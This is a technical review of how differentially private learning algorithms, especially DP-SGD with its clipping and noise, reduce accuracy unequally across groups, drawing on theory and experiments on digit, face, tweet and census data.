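# Differential privacy and fairness: which private learning algorithms reduce accuracy equally across groups

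## What equal loss means and where the noise can enter

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's record. Computer scientists led by Cynthia Dwork introduced it in 2006 for databases of personal information. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) lists the US Census Bureau, Google, Facebook and Apple among the organisations that have since used it in data products. In machine learning, the computation is the training of a model. An attacker who queries the trained model can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. A differentially private algorithm adds random noise to obscure the effect of any single record.

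The noise reduces accuracy, and it can do so more for some groups than for others. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov trained image and text classifiers with the most common private algorithm and found that accuracy dropped most for underrepresented groups. Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues report in *Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020) that this study's gender classifier did much worse on Black faces than on white ones. Other private algorithms might distribute the loss more evenly, depending on where they add noise and how "evenly" is defined.

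### What differential privacy guarantees

The definition in *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for researchers and engineers, starts from two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains a single extra record. An algorithm A that makes random choices satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

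The inequality must hold whichever of the two datasets has the extra record. Someone who sees only the output can therefore tell little about whether that record was included. The privacy budget, ε, limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

Suppose a bank trains a model to screen loan applications. Without Maria's record, there is a 10% chance that training produces a model that rejects applicants from her street. If we ignore δ, adding her record with ε = 0.1 can raise that chance to at most about 11%, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. With ε = 1, the limit is about 27%. With ε = 10, the formula allows a factor of about 22,000, so on its own it rules out very little.

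Analysts who publish simple statistics usually keep ε below 1, while deep learning practitioners accept values up to about 10, according to *How to DP-fy ML*. The benchmark in *Where to Intervene?* (2026) covers a wider range, with twelve values of ε from 0.05 to 20, partly because even weak formal guarantees can make attacks less successful in practice.

The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for failure. In the worst case it is the probability that the output exposes a given record outright, so the usual advice is to keep it far below one divided by the number of records. With 50,000 records and a δ of one in a million, the expected number of exposed records is at most 0.05.

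The amount of noise needed for a given ε depends on sensitivity, the most that one record can change the quantity being released. A head count has a sensitivity of 1. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, adds noise whose average size is the sensitivity divided by ε, so a count released at ε = 0.1 is typically off by about 10. That is an error of 0.1% for a group of 10,000 people but 20% for a group of 50, even though both groups have the same privacy guarantee and the same average noise.

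One record's influence on a model during training can be arbitrarily large, so many private algorithms first clip it by scaling down any contribution whose norm (its length as a vector) exceeds a set bound. Clipping gives the sensitivity a known value, but it distorts the contributions it shortens.

### From a record to a finished model

Maria sends the bank her record, which contains her income, occupation, sex and repayment history. The bank pools it with other records and trains a model on them. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to minimise an objective, usually the average loss. The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. For each record, the algorithm computes a gradient, which measures how small changes in the parameters would alter the loss on that record, and it uses these gradients to update the parameters.

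Noise added at any point along this path protects everything later computed from the noisy result. Researchers call this property immunity to post-processing, and it lets developers choose where to add the noise. *Not one but many Tradeoffs* (2020) uses three categories: before, during and after learning. *SoK* (Yao and Juarez, 2025), a survey of why private learning can be unfair, covers algorithms for six locations.

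| Where the noise enters | What happens there | Whom Maria must trust with her record |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Each person randomises their own record before sending it, for example by randomised response, which reports the true value with a set probability and another value otherwise. | Nobody else |
| The training objective | The developer adds random terms to the function and then minimises the altered version (objective perturbation). | The developer |
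| The gradients | DP-SGD, the most common private algorithm, clips each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. | The developer |
| The votes of an ensemble | In PATE, "teacher" models train on separate parts of the private data, and their noisy votes supply labels for training a "student" model. | The developer |
| The finished parameters | The developer trains without noise and adds it to the final parameters (output perturbation). | The developer |
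| The updates from clients | In DP-FedAvg, phones or organisations train on their own records, and noise goes into the aggregate of their clipped updates. | The server that combines the updates, which sees them but not the record |

As a seventh option, a developer who never releases the model and answers only a limited number of queries can add noise to each prediction.

*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes central, local and distributed trust models. Under central DP, a trusted party holds the raw records and adds the noise. Local differential privacy (LDP) needs no such party, but each person's randomised record must look nearly the same whatever the true values were, which takes much more noise. Distributed DP is a compromise in which each client adds a little noise, and cryptography or secure hardware hides the individual contributions so that the server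 sees only their total. According to *How to DP-fy ML*, if the local approach needs noise of size 1 on each client, the distributed approach needs about 1/√n on each of n clients, or 0.01 with 10,000 clients.

The same guide gives a rule of thumb that privacy is easier to add, and reduces accuracy less, the further the noise is from the data. Noise added later also protects less. Noisy gradients protect every intermediate version of the model as well as the final one, but noise in the finished parameters protects only the finished model, so the bank has to keep everything before it secret. The rule concerns total accuracy, and two algorithms with the same total loss of accuracy can still divide it very differently between groups.

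### Equal loss and the gaps within one model

A group is a set of people who share a protected attribute such as sex or race, though some image benchmarks treat a class of pictures, such as handwritten eights, as a group. A group's accuracy loss is the model's accuracy on that group when trained without differential privacy minus its accuracy when trained with it. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) proposed that this loss should be the same for every group. The paper calls this condition "equality of privacy impact" and also uses the phrase "equal utility loss".

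An invented example shows how equal loss differs from the more familiar measure, the gap between groups. The gap and the accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Gap | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 90% | 80% | 10 | | |
| Private model 1 | 85% | 75% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Private model 2 | 82% | 80% | 2 | 8 | 0 |
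| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 40 | 30 |

Private model 1 meets the standard of equal utility loss, although group B is as far behind as before. Private model 2 nearly closes the accuracy gap but violates the standard, because only group A loses accuracy. In general, the new gap equals the old gap minus the amount by which group A's loss exceeds group B's, so equal losses leave the gap unchanged.

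The equal-loss standard has a real limitation, because a bank that adds privacy to a badly skewed model with equal loss across groups still has a badly skewed model. Whether this matters depends on the question. Xu and colleagues wanted to isolate what privacy adds, and argued that DP should not impose extra loss on a protected group however unfair the original model was. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, make the same kind of comparison but call it only a first step, since the eventual aim is a private model that is fair overall.

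Private training can also reduce accuracy more for the group that had higher accuracy without it. Xu and colleagues trained an income classifier on Dutch census data with DP-SGD at ε = 2.66. Accuracy for men fell 15.3 points, from 80.1% without privacy to 64.8%, while accuracy for women fell 4.7 points, from 77.4% to 72.8%. Men went from 2.7 points ahead of women to 8.0 points behind. A report that gave only the size of the gap would miss this reversal.

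Accuracy is one of several within-model measures. Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the true outcome and S for the group. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

Equalized odds makes the comparison among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

For the bank, this means the chance of approval is the same in both groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. Neither formula includes the non-private model, so measuring what privacy changed requires computing either one for both the non-private and private models.

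Whether privacy causes equal loss across groups can depend on the measure, so a claim of equal loss is incomplete without one. Suppose each group has 100 applicants and privacy causes five new errors in each. In group A, the model now rejects five people it used to approve correctly, while in group B it approves five people it used to reject correctly. Accuracy falls by 5 percentage points in both groups, but the difference between their approval rates shifts by 10 points. Demelius and colleagues found a similar disagreement on Adult, a US census dataset, where DP-SGD significantly widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC-ROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

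### Excessive risk, and models that guess

Theorists mostly work with the loss in place of accuracy. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, define the excessive risk of group a as

R(a) = E[L(θ̃; D_a)] − L(θ*; D_a)

Here D_a is the group's data, L is the average loss on it, θ* and θ̃ are the parameters of the non-private and private models, and E is the average over the random noise. Excessive risk is thus the expected rise in a group's loss when the private model replaces the non-private one. Tran and colleagues measure the distance between each group's excessive risk and that of the whole population, and call the outcome purely fair when this distance is zero for every group.

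The loss is a smooth function of the parameters, so we can use calculus to work out how a small random shift in them affects each group. Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips between right and wrong. Under the common logarithmic loss, if a model's confidence in a correct answer falls from 95% to 55%, its loss on that example rises from about 0.05 to 0.60 but its accuracy does not change. A group can therefore accumulate excessive risk before it loses any accuracy. A group's excessive risk can also be negative, because θ* minimises the loss for the whole population and other parameters may suit that group better.

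A model that guesses at random is a problem for nearly all of these measures. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data, and a classifier trained under a very strict privacy budget comes close to this. In the invented example, random guessing closes the accuracy gap completely and also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. A model that rejects every applicant satisfies them too, because all its positive rates are zero. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) cites a 2019 proof that exact fairness and DP cannot coexist with non-trivial accuracy. The proof does not rule out these models because their accuracy is trivial.

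Farrand and colleagues saw the start of this collapse in a classifier that detected smiles in celebrity photographs. When women made up 90% of the training images, overall accuracy was 91.7% without privacy, 87.5% at ε = 16.2, 85.6% at ε = 4.98 and 71.1% at ε = 1.15. Except under the most extreme imbalance, the accuracy gap was closest to the non-private model's at the strictest budget. Farrand and colleagues suggest that heavy noise obscured the training signal equally for every group. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024) reports a similar pattern in language models. Under strict budgets, equalized odds improved on both of its datasets, but the models became less useful and predicted fewer positive cases.

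The equal-loss standard rules out some of these cases. Random guessing lowers group A's accuracy by 40 points and group B's by only 30, so it fails. But if both groups had started at 90%, each would lose 40 points and random guessing would pass. Tran and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the private mechanism still minimises the overall loss reasonably well. Experimenters can similarly guard against them by reporting overall accuracy next to any claim of equal loss.

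### What a comparison must hold constant

Comparing two private algorithms requires the same ε and δ, but equal values do not always mean equal protection. Under the definition above, neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of a record. Some papers let one record replace another instead, and at the same ε that guarantee is roughly twice as strong. The unit of protection matters even more, because a guarantee of ε = 2 for each record weakens to ε = 40 for a customer who can contribute 20 records. Federated systems often protect everything a client holds, whereas DP-SGD in its usual form protects single examples. In LDP, ε covers each person's report before any pooling. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) explains that PATE needs unlabelled public data to train the student. A rival without such data is at a disadvantage.

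Each algorithm also needs its own tuning of settings such as the learning rate, batch size and clipping bound. Many studies of DP-SGD reused the settings that worked best without privacy. When Demelius and colleagues tuned the private models separately, overall accuracy rose on all six of their datasets, and the accuracy gap narrowed significantly on three. An untuned algorithm can therefore look less fair than it is. The non-private model must be tuned as carefully, because the accuracy lost to privacy is measured against it, and a weak baseline makes that loss look small. Each tuning run on the private data also reveals a little more about that data, so a strict comparison has to count these runs toward the privacy budget.

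Finally, private training is random, so a single run can be misleading. In an experiment on the Adult dataset in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025), the 95% confidence interval for the measured disparity between groups widened from about 0.05 at ε = 0.1 to about 0.10 at ε = 0.01. Researchers need the most repetitions under strict privacy budgets, which is also where privacy reduces accuracy most. Tran and colleagues averaged their results over 100 repetitions.

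Few studies meet all these conditions. Yao and Juarez reviewed 20 studies and found only one, on PATE, that compared the disparities of DP-SGD with those of another algorithm under the same conditions. That count may be slightly too low, since they also describe an experiment with DP-SGD and output perturbation on the same datasets. Most rankings of private algorithms by fairness still have to combine results from different datasets, privacy budgets and measures.

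## How clipping and noise in DP-SGD act on each group

DP-SGD clips every record's gradient to the same bound, and every group gets the same noise because all groups share one model. The effects can still be very unequal because groups differ in how many records they contribute, how large their gradients are and how sharply their loss rises when noise shifts the parameters.

### The algorithm

Martin Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). The developer sets a learning rate η, a clipping bound C, a noise multiplier z and a batch size b. Each training step then has five parts:

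1. Draw a random batch of about b records.
2. For each record i in the batch, compute the gradient g_i of its loss at the current parameters θ_t.
3. Clip each gradient: ḡ_i = g_i × min(1, C/‖g_i‖).
4. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise and divide by the batch size: g̃ = (1/b) × (Σ ḡ_i + N(0, z²C²I)).
5. Move the parameters against the result: θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηg̃.

With C = 1, clipping leaves a gradient of norm 0.6 unchanged and shrinks one of norm 50 to norm 1. The noise is an independent random number for each parameter, with mean zero and standard deviation zC.

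Clipping ensures that one record can change the sum by at most C (its sensitivity), and z sets the size of the noise relative to C. Ordinary deep learning often clips gradients too, but usually after averaging them, which would not limit a single record's influence. Because every step uses the private data again, an "accountant" procedure adds up the privacy loss during training. Under the accounting method Abadi's team invented, the total ε grows with the square root of the number of steps.

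### A rare class in one batch

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) examined clipping and noise on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They cut the number of eights in the training set from 5,851 to 500, choosing that digit because the non-private model missed it most often. They then trained a small network with 431,000 parameters on the remaining 54,649 images. They used a batch size of 256, a clipping bound of 1 and a noise multiplier of 0.8, which gave ε = 6.23 after 60 passes through the data.

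An average batch contains 256 × 500/54,649 ≈ 2.3 eights and about 28 images of each full-sized class. Clipping limits each image's gradient to a norm of at most 1, so the eights can move the summed gradient by at most 2.3 in any direction, and a full-sized class can move it by at most 28. The noise in any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 0.8. The eights can therefore contribute at most about 3 times that standard deviation, compared with 35 times for a full-sized class.

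Clipping also removes an advantage that a rare class has in ordinary training. Early in a run without clipping or noise, the average gradient of the eights had a norm of 12, compared with less than 3 for the well-represented classes. Multiplying each norm by the number of images from that class in a batch gives a total of about 28 for the eights and at most 84 for a well-represented class, a ratio of roughly one to three. With clipping, the largest possible totals are 2.3 and 28, a ratio of one to twelve.

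A single batch exaggerates the effect of the noise, however, because noise from different batches partly cancels. Over one pass through the data, about 213 batches, the total noise in a fixed direction has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √213 ≈ 12. The eights could contribute up to 500, but only if all their gradients pointed the same way throughout, which is probably least realistic late in training. Most of the noise lies in other directions. Across all 431,000 parameters, its length is about 525 in each batch, about twice the 256 that the clipped gradients could reach together.

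Xu and colleagues put the effect on each group into a formula. If a batch has b_k records from group k, the expected error in that group's average gradient is at most

C/(b_k ε) + (1/b_k) × Σ max(0, |g_i| − C)

where the sum runs over the group's records and ε is the budget for one batch. The first term comes from the noise and is larger for a group with few records. The second is the average length that clipping removes, so it is larger for a group with long gradients. Raising C shrinks the second term but increases the first. A developer who picks the best C for the whole batch ends up closer to the best value for the group with short gradients.

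The group with longer gradients can be the majority. On the Adult census data, men made up two thirds of the records, yet they had longer gradients under DP-SGD and lost more accuracy than women. Men also had longer gradients and lost more accuracy on the Dutch data, where the two groups were almost equal in size. Xu and colleagues concluded that long gradients are the direct cause of the unequal accuracy loss, and that small group size is one of several things that can produce long gradients.

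### Clipping alone, noise alone and both together

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained the MNIST model with each part of DP-SGD switched off.

| Training run | Norm of the eights' average gradient | Accuracy on eights |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 epochs | 97% |
| Clipping only | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 epochs | 93% |
| Noise only | High at first, then a quick drop | 93% |
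| Clipping and noise | Up to 170, still 110 after 60 epochs | 77% |

Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the eights by 4 percentage points. The full algorithm, which combines them, lowered it by 20 points, more than the 8 points the separate effects add up to. The well-represented classes lost only about 1 point.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest why combining clipping and noise is so much worse than using either alone. With noise alone, the gradients of the eights had norms above 20, large enough to outweigh the noise. With clipping alone, the gradients were small but could still update parts of the model that the other classes did not affect. With both, the gradients were small and the noise was of similar size. The problem also reinforces itself, because a model that has not learned the eights produces large gradients for them, and clipping reduces a gradient with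 a norm of 110 by more than 99%.

Neither of the milder runs is differentially private, because the guarantee needs both steps.

### Splitting excessive risk into two parts

Tran and colleagues derived separate expressions for the excessive risk from clipping and from noise in one training step. Let g_a be the average gradient of group a, g_B that of the batch and g_D that of the whole dataset, with a bar for the clipped versions. Let ψ be the noise. The private step moves the parameters by −η(ḡ_B + ψ), and a second-order Taylor expansion gives the group's new loss:

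L(θ_{t+1}; D_a) ≈ L(θ_t; D_a) − η g_a·(ḡ_B + ψ) + (η²/2)(ḡ_B + ψ)ᵀH_a(ḡ_B + ψ)

H_a is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the group's loss. It describes curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. The noise has mean zero, so every term that contains ψ only once disappears on average. Subtracting the same expansion for a non-private step leaves two parts:

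Clipping: η g_a·(g_D − ḡ_D) + (η²/2) E[ḡ_BᵀH_aḡ_B − g_BᵀH_a g_B]

Noise: (η²/2) C²z² Tr(H_a)

The first term of the clipping part usually matters most, and it is large when clipping reduces movement in the direction that would have lowered group a's loss. The noise part depends on the group only through the trace of its Hessian, Tr(H_a), which is the sum of the curvatures over all parameters. In a model with one parameter, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the expected loss by 0.01 if the curvature is 2, and by 0.1 if it is 20. The same trace determines the effect of noise in the finished parameters, which a later section covers.

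DP-SGD adds noise to the sum and then divides by b, but Tran and colleagues add the noise after the division in their proof. For the algorithm as set out above, the noise part of the formula should therefore also be divided by b², or 65,536 for a batch of 256. This does not change which group suffers more from noise, but it does change the size of the noise part relative to the clipping part.

For a linear classifier with the logarithmic loss, let x be the input, y the true label as a one-hot vector, and f the vector of predicted probabilities. Then the gradient has norm ‖y − f‖ × ‖x‖, and the Hessian has trace (1 − Σ f_k²) × ‖x‖². For fixed f, doubling the length of x doubles the gradient norm and quadruples the trace. The table applies these formulas to a two-class classifier with inputs of length 1.

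| Probability given to the correct answer | Gradient norm | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.095 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1.34 | 0.095 |

Clipping therefore has the largest effect on records that the model gets badly wrong. Noise mostly affects records whose predictions are uncertain because they have a small margin, meaning that they are close to the decision boundary. If many applicants from Maria's group are close to the bank's approval threshold, a small random shift in the parameters reverses more of the decisions about them. Tran and colleagues observed the same association between large input norms, high curvature and closeness to the boundary in a small neural network trained on bank marketing data.

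They also proved a condition under which clipping harms group a more than group b. With p_a and p_b as the two groups' shares of the data, it is

‖g_a‖(p_a − p_a²/2) ≥ (5/2)C + ‖g_b‖(1 + p_b + p_b²/2)

For two groups of equal size, this requires ‖g_a‖ to be at least 6.7C + 4.3‖g_b‖. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, and small groups rarely meet it. In the MNIST experiment, the eights were 0.9% of the data and lost by far the most accuracy, but their highest reported gradient norm was 170. They would have needed a norm of about 275 to satisfy the inequality, even if the other classes had an average gradient of zero.

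### Changes in the direction of the step

Clipping can change the direction of the sum of the gradients, even though it preserves the direction of each one. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) argues that this change in direction is the main source of unequal loss across groups.

Suppose a batch has nine records from group B, each with gradient (1, 0), and one from group A with gradient (0, 10). The sum is (9, 10), so the step helps both groups. With C = 1, clipping leaves group B's gradients unchanged but cuts group A's to (0, 1). The sum becomes (9, 1), which is rotated by about 42 degrees and points almost entirely in group B's direction. Multiplying all ten gradients by 0.1 instead would shorten the sum but keep its original direction. DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a modified algorithm from the same paper, is based on this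 uniform scaling.

A step that is too short does limited harm, because a higher learning rate can make up for it. Changing the learning rate can't correct a step in the wrong direction, and the error accumulates if clipping keeps turning the step away from the same group. Esipova and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on MNIST, with eights making up about 1% of the training data. They added no noise and trained one model with only the length errors and another with only the direction errors. With length errors, accuracy was 99.0% on twos and 93.5% on eights. With direction errors, it was 96.8% on twos and 84.1% on eights.

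They also derived a condition for direction errors to harm group a more than group b. It compares the angle between each group's gradient and the batch gradient before and after clipping:

E[‖ḡ_B‖(cos θ_a − cos θ̄_a)] > (‖g_b‖/‖g_a‖) × E[‖ḡ_B‖(cos θ_b − cos θ̄_b)] + E[‖ḡ_B‖²]/‖g_a‖

Here θ_a is the angle between group a's gradient and the batch gradient, and θ̄_a is the angle after clipping. In the ten-record example, the left side is about 0.57 and the right side about 0.05, so the condition correctly identifies group A as the one harmed. Tran and colleagues' condition does not hold in this example, where its left side is 0.95 and its right side is 4.8. Their proof replaces products of vectors with products of norms, which discards the angles. On the Adult data, Esipova and colleagues found that the earlier lower bound on the difference between the groups was negative at every step, although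 clipping was harming one group more. Their own bound stayed close to the true difference in direction error.

Esipova and colleagues give noise a smaller role because it has no preferred direction and tends to cancel over many steps. It does tend to cancel in the average path of the parameters, but the curvature term in Tran and colleagues' formula does not cancel in the same way. On a bowl-shaped loss, random shifts raise the expected loss even if they average to zero. Esipova and colleagues also point out that the per-step terms do not add up to the excessive risk of the finished model, which limits what we can conclude about the final gap from either formula.

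### Theorems for two-layer networks

Most neural networks do not satisfy the assumptions behind these formulas. Many use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, so their loss has kinks where second derivatives do not exist. Xu and Chen (2026) proved a bound for a two-layer ReLU network in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*.

In their model, each input has two patches. One contains a feature that identifies the class, and the other contains random noise unrelated to it. Each class has a common version of its feature and a rarer one, which define a majority and a minority group. The bound on a group's test loss after T steps depends on three quantities:

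- γ, the group's expected share of the data.
- Λ = C/(‖u‖ + σ_p√d), the clipping factor, where u is the group's feature, σ_p is the standard deviation of the noise in the images and d is the length of a patch. A smaller Λ means heavier clipping.
- F = ‖u‖/σ_n, the feature-to-noise ratio, where σ_n is the standard deviation of the privacy noise.

With n training examples, m neurons for each class and a starting loss of L₀, the bound is

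loss ≤ exp(−Ω(Λγ‖u‖²T/m)) × L₀ + O(1/(√n γΛ)) + O(m/(γΛF))

The symbols Ω and O omit constants. The first term shrinks as training continues, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third comes from the privacy noise. If two groups differ only in size, and one is a twelfth as large as the other, the smaller group's privacy term is twelve times as large. Xu and Chen also proved a lower bound on the expected loss. The privacy term in that bound grows as γ and F fall, which matters because a larger upper bound alone does not prove a larger loss.

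A test of the result used artificial data with four groups. The group with the strongest feature (length 4) made up 44% of the data, and the one with the weakest (length 0.5) made up 11%. As the noise increased, the test losses rose and the gaps between groups widened. In the formula, the privacy term for the weakest group is about 13 times that for the strongest. Group size contributes a factor of 4 and feature length a factor of 8, but clipping reduces the ratio by a factor of 2.4 because the strong feature produces longer gradients. Since the strongest group was also the largest, the experiment gives little evidence about whether group size or feature length matters more.

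This is compatible with Tran and colleagues' finding that long inputs make a group more vulnerable, because the two results concern different kinds of length. In Xu and Chen's model, a longer feature helps the network recognise the class, and this outweighs the heavier clipping. More irrelevant noise in the image also lengthens the gradient but doesn't help the network recognise the class. Whether long inputs help or harm a real group therefore depends on how much of their length carries useful information.

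*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends this model to examples that are unusual within their own class. A network can classify such examples by memorising detailed patterns that typical examples lack. Clipping shrinks the updates that let the network memorise these patterns, and noise disrupts what remains. In a simulation, the network learned the main features and the unusual patterns to a similar degree without privacy, but it learned the unusual patterns far less with DP-SGD at ε = 8.

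Zhang and colleagues then trained models on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and ranked the test images by how much each one added to the variation within its class. Accuracy was nearly uniform across the ranking without privacy, but with DP-SGD it was much lower for the most unusual images. The experiments support the proposed mechanism better than the theorem does, because the theorem compares only upper bounds on the two error rates. The experiments did not test demographic groups, but a group with many atypical records could lose accuracy in the same way, even if it is large.

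### Assumptions and disagreements

The analyses make different assumptions and describe different quantities.

| Analysis | What it describes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Error in a group's gradient in one batch | A gradient treated as a single number; Laplace noise in place of Gaussian |
| Tran and colleagues, split into two parts | Approximate change in a group's loss in one step | A loss with second derivatives |
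| Tran and colleagues, clipping condition | Which of two groups clipping harms more in one step | A smooth, convex (bowl-shaped) loss; a small learning rate; little variation between batches |
| Esipova and colleagues, direction condition | Which of two groups direction errors harm more in one step | A convex loss with continuous second derivatives; a small learning rate |
| Xu and Chen | Test loss after training, up to unknown constants | Two layers, the second fixed; features at right angles to one another; large batches; privacy noise that is small relative to the features |
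| Zhang and colleagues | Upper bounds on error for typical and unusual examples | A similar network; large batches; patterns in the image noise that differ by class |

Tran and colleagues disagree most clearly with Xu and Chen about group size. Tran and colleagues concluded from their experiments that it may not play a prime role, whereas Xu and Chen's bound is inversely proportional to a group's share of the data. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Tran and colleagues' condition takes the gradient norms as given, although a group's size helps determine them. In the MNIST experiment, the eights had large gradients largely because the researchers had deleted more than 90% of those digits. Yao and Juarez take a similar view in their survey, where they describe the private algorithm as the direct cause of unequal loss and say that properties of the data affect the loss through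 that algorithm.

It is less clear whether clipping or noise matters more. Esipova and colleagues attribute the disparity to clipping, specifically to its effect on the gradient's direction. But in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, noise alone reduced accuracy on the eights as much as clipping alone did, and most of the loss appeared only when both were present. That experiment did not separate clipping's length errors from its direction errors, and the MNIST test that did had no noise. A run with noise but no direction errors would show how much of the combined loss comes from direction errors.

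The answer also depends on the clipping bound C. Both MNIST experiments used heavy clipping. If C is larger than nearly all the gradient norms, clipping hardly changes the direction of the step, but the noise part grows with C². A developer who raises C to protect a group with large gradients therefore exposes groups near the decision boundary to more noise.

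## What experiments with DP-SGD have measured

In most experiments, DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. The difference ranges from less than one percentage point to more than 60, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up the training rather than from the privacy budget.

### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested DP-SGD on faces, tweets, nature photographs and handwritten digits, aiming for ε below 10. They also trained a language model on Reddit posts, but with federated learning, which a later section covers.

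In the face experiment, a network was trained to classify gender using 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. This evidence is limited because the 5,000 test images had the same proportions, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned people. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error on 83 faces is about 9 percentage points either way. The darker-skinned faces also came mostly or entirely from a second dataset, so differences between the photographs may have contributed to the gap.

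Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a second face model, which classified age, and compared its accuracy across 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on combinations with fewer images. The combinations with the lowest accuracy in the non-private model lost the most accuracy under DP-SGD, a pattern they call "the poor become poorer".

The tweet experiment trained models to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. All the models learned the standard tweets almost perfectly, but at ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99 accuracy on the African-American English tweets dropped much more than it did without privacy. To speed up training, the researchers had tagged 90% of the tweets with an emoji that indicated both sentiment and dialect. The models could learn this shortcut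 from about 54,000 standard tweets but only about 900 African-American English ones, so the result is stronger evidence about how DP-SGD handles rare signals than about how it handles dialect.

The nature photographs came from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal images. The largest of the eight classes, birds, had 20,574 images, and the smallest, ray-finned fishes, had 1,119. At ε = 4.67, the private model was nearly as accurate as the non-private one on the large classes but much less accurate on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception, a small class that both models classified well. Private training took about four days, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov completed it with only one combination of settings.

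### Rare eights and the learning rate

In the digit experiment described earlier, the private model correctly classified 77% of the rare eights, 20 points lower than the non-private model, and 98% of the twos, 1 point lower. The gap between the rare class and the common ones was at least 20 points at every ε the researchers tried, compared with less than 3 points without privacy. Larger batches narrowed the gap but raised ε, and longer training did not help. With only 50 eights, the private model could not learn the class at any ε below 10.

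Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same number of eights, batch size, clipping bound, noise multiplier and number of epochs, and accuracy on eights fell by 68 points, from 92.9% to 24.9%. The reported values of ε differ slightly (6.23 in the original and 6.55 in the replication) because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov calculated theirs as if the training set still had all 60,000 images.

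The learning rate probably explains most of the difference. It was 0.05 in the original experiment and 0.01 in the replication. If clipping shortens nearly every gradient to length C, the size of each training step is proportional to the learning rate times C. The replication therefore took steps about a fifth as long, and its model learned much less in the same number of epochs.

Xu and colleagues' tests of other clipping bounds support this explanation. Raising C to 5 makes the product the same as in the original experiment, and ε doesn't change because the noise grows with C. The private model then reached 82% accuracy on eights and 98% on twos, close to the original 77% and 98%.

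| Experiment | Eights in training | Learning rate × C | Accuracy loss on twos (points) | Accuracy loss on eights (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | 500 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |
| Xu and colleagues, C = 1 | 500 | 0.01 | 7.1 | 68.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, C = 5 | 500 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, C = 1, all eights kept | 5,851 | 0.01 | 8.5 | 7.2 |

When all the eights were kept, accuracy fell by similar amounts on the two digits, so the shortage of examples causes nearly all the inequality in this dataset. Better settings reduce the accuracy losses but don't make them equal. As Xu and colleagues raised C from 1 to 5, the loss on eights remained 7 to 10 times the loss on twos. Esipova and colleagues found a similar inequality with a different small network at ε = 5.90. Averaged over five runs, accuracy fell 57.9 points on eights and 8.9 on twos.

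### Men and women in census data

Real demographic groups differ in more than size. Xu and colleagues trained logistic regression models on two census datasets, Adult and Dutch, and then changed the ratio of men to women in each.

| Dataset | ε | Men | Women | Men's accuracy loss (points) | Women's accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 3.10 | 30,527 | 14,695 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
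| Adult, balanced sample | 3.99 | 14,000 | 14,000 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Dutch, original | 2.66 | 30,273 | 30,147 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Dutch, sample with fewer women | 3.29 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 | 24.0 |

On Adult, men lost more accuracy even when the groups were equal in size. On the Dutch data, removing two thirds of the women reversed the inequality. Women's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 46.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Group size matters, as Xu and Chen's theory predicts, but it does not alone determine which group loses more. Esipova and colleagues also found unequal losses on a sex-balanced version of Adult, using a neural network at ε = 3.41.

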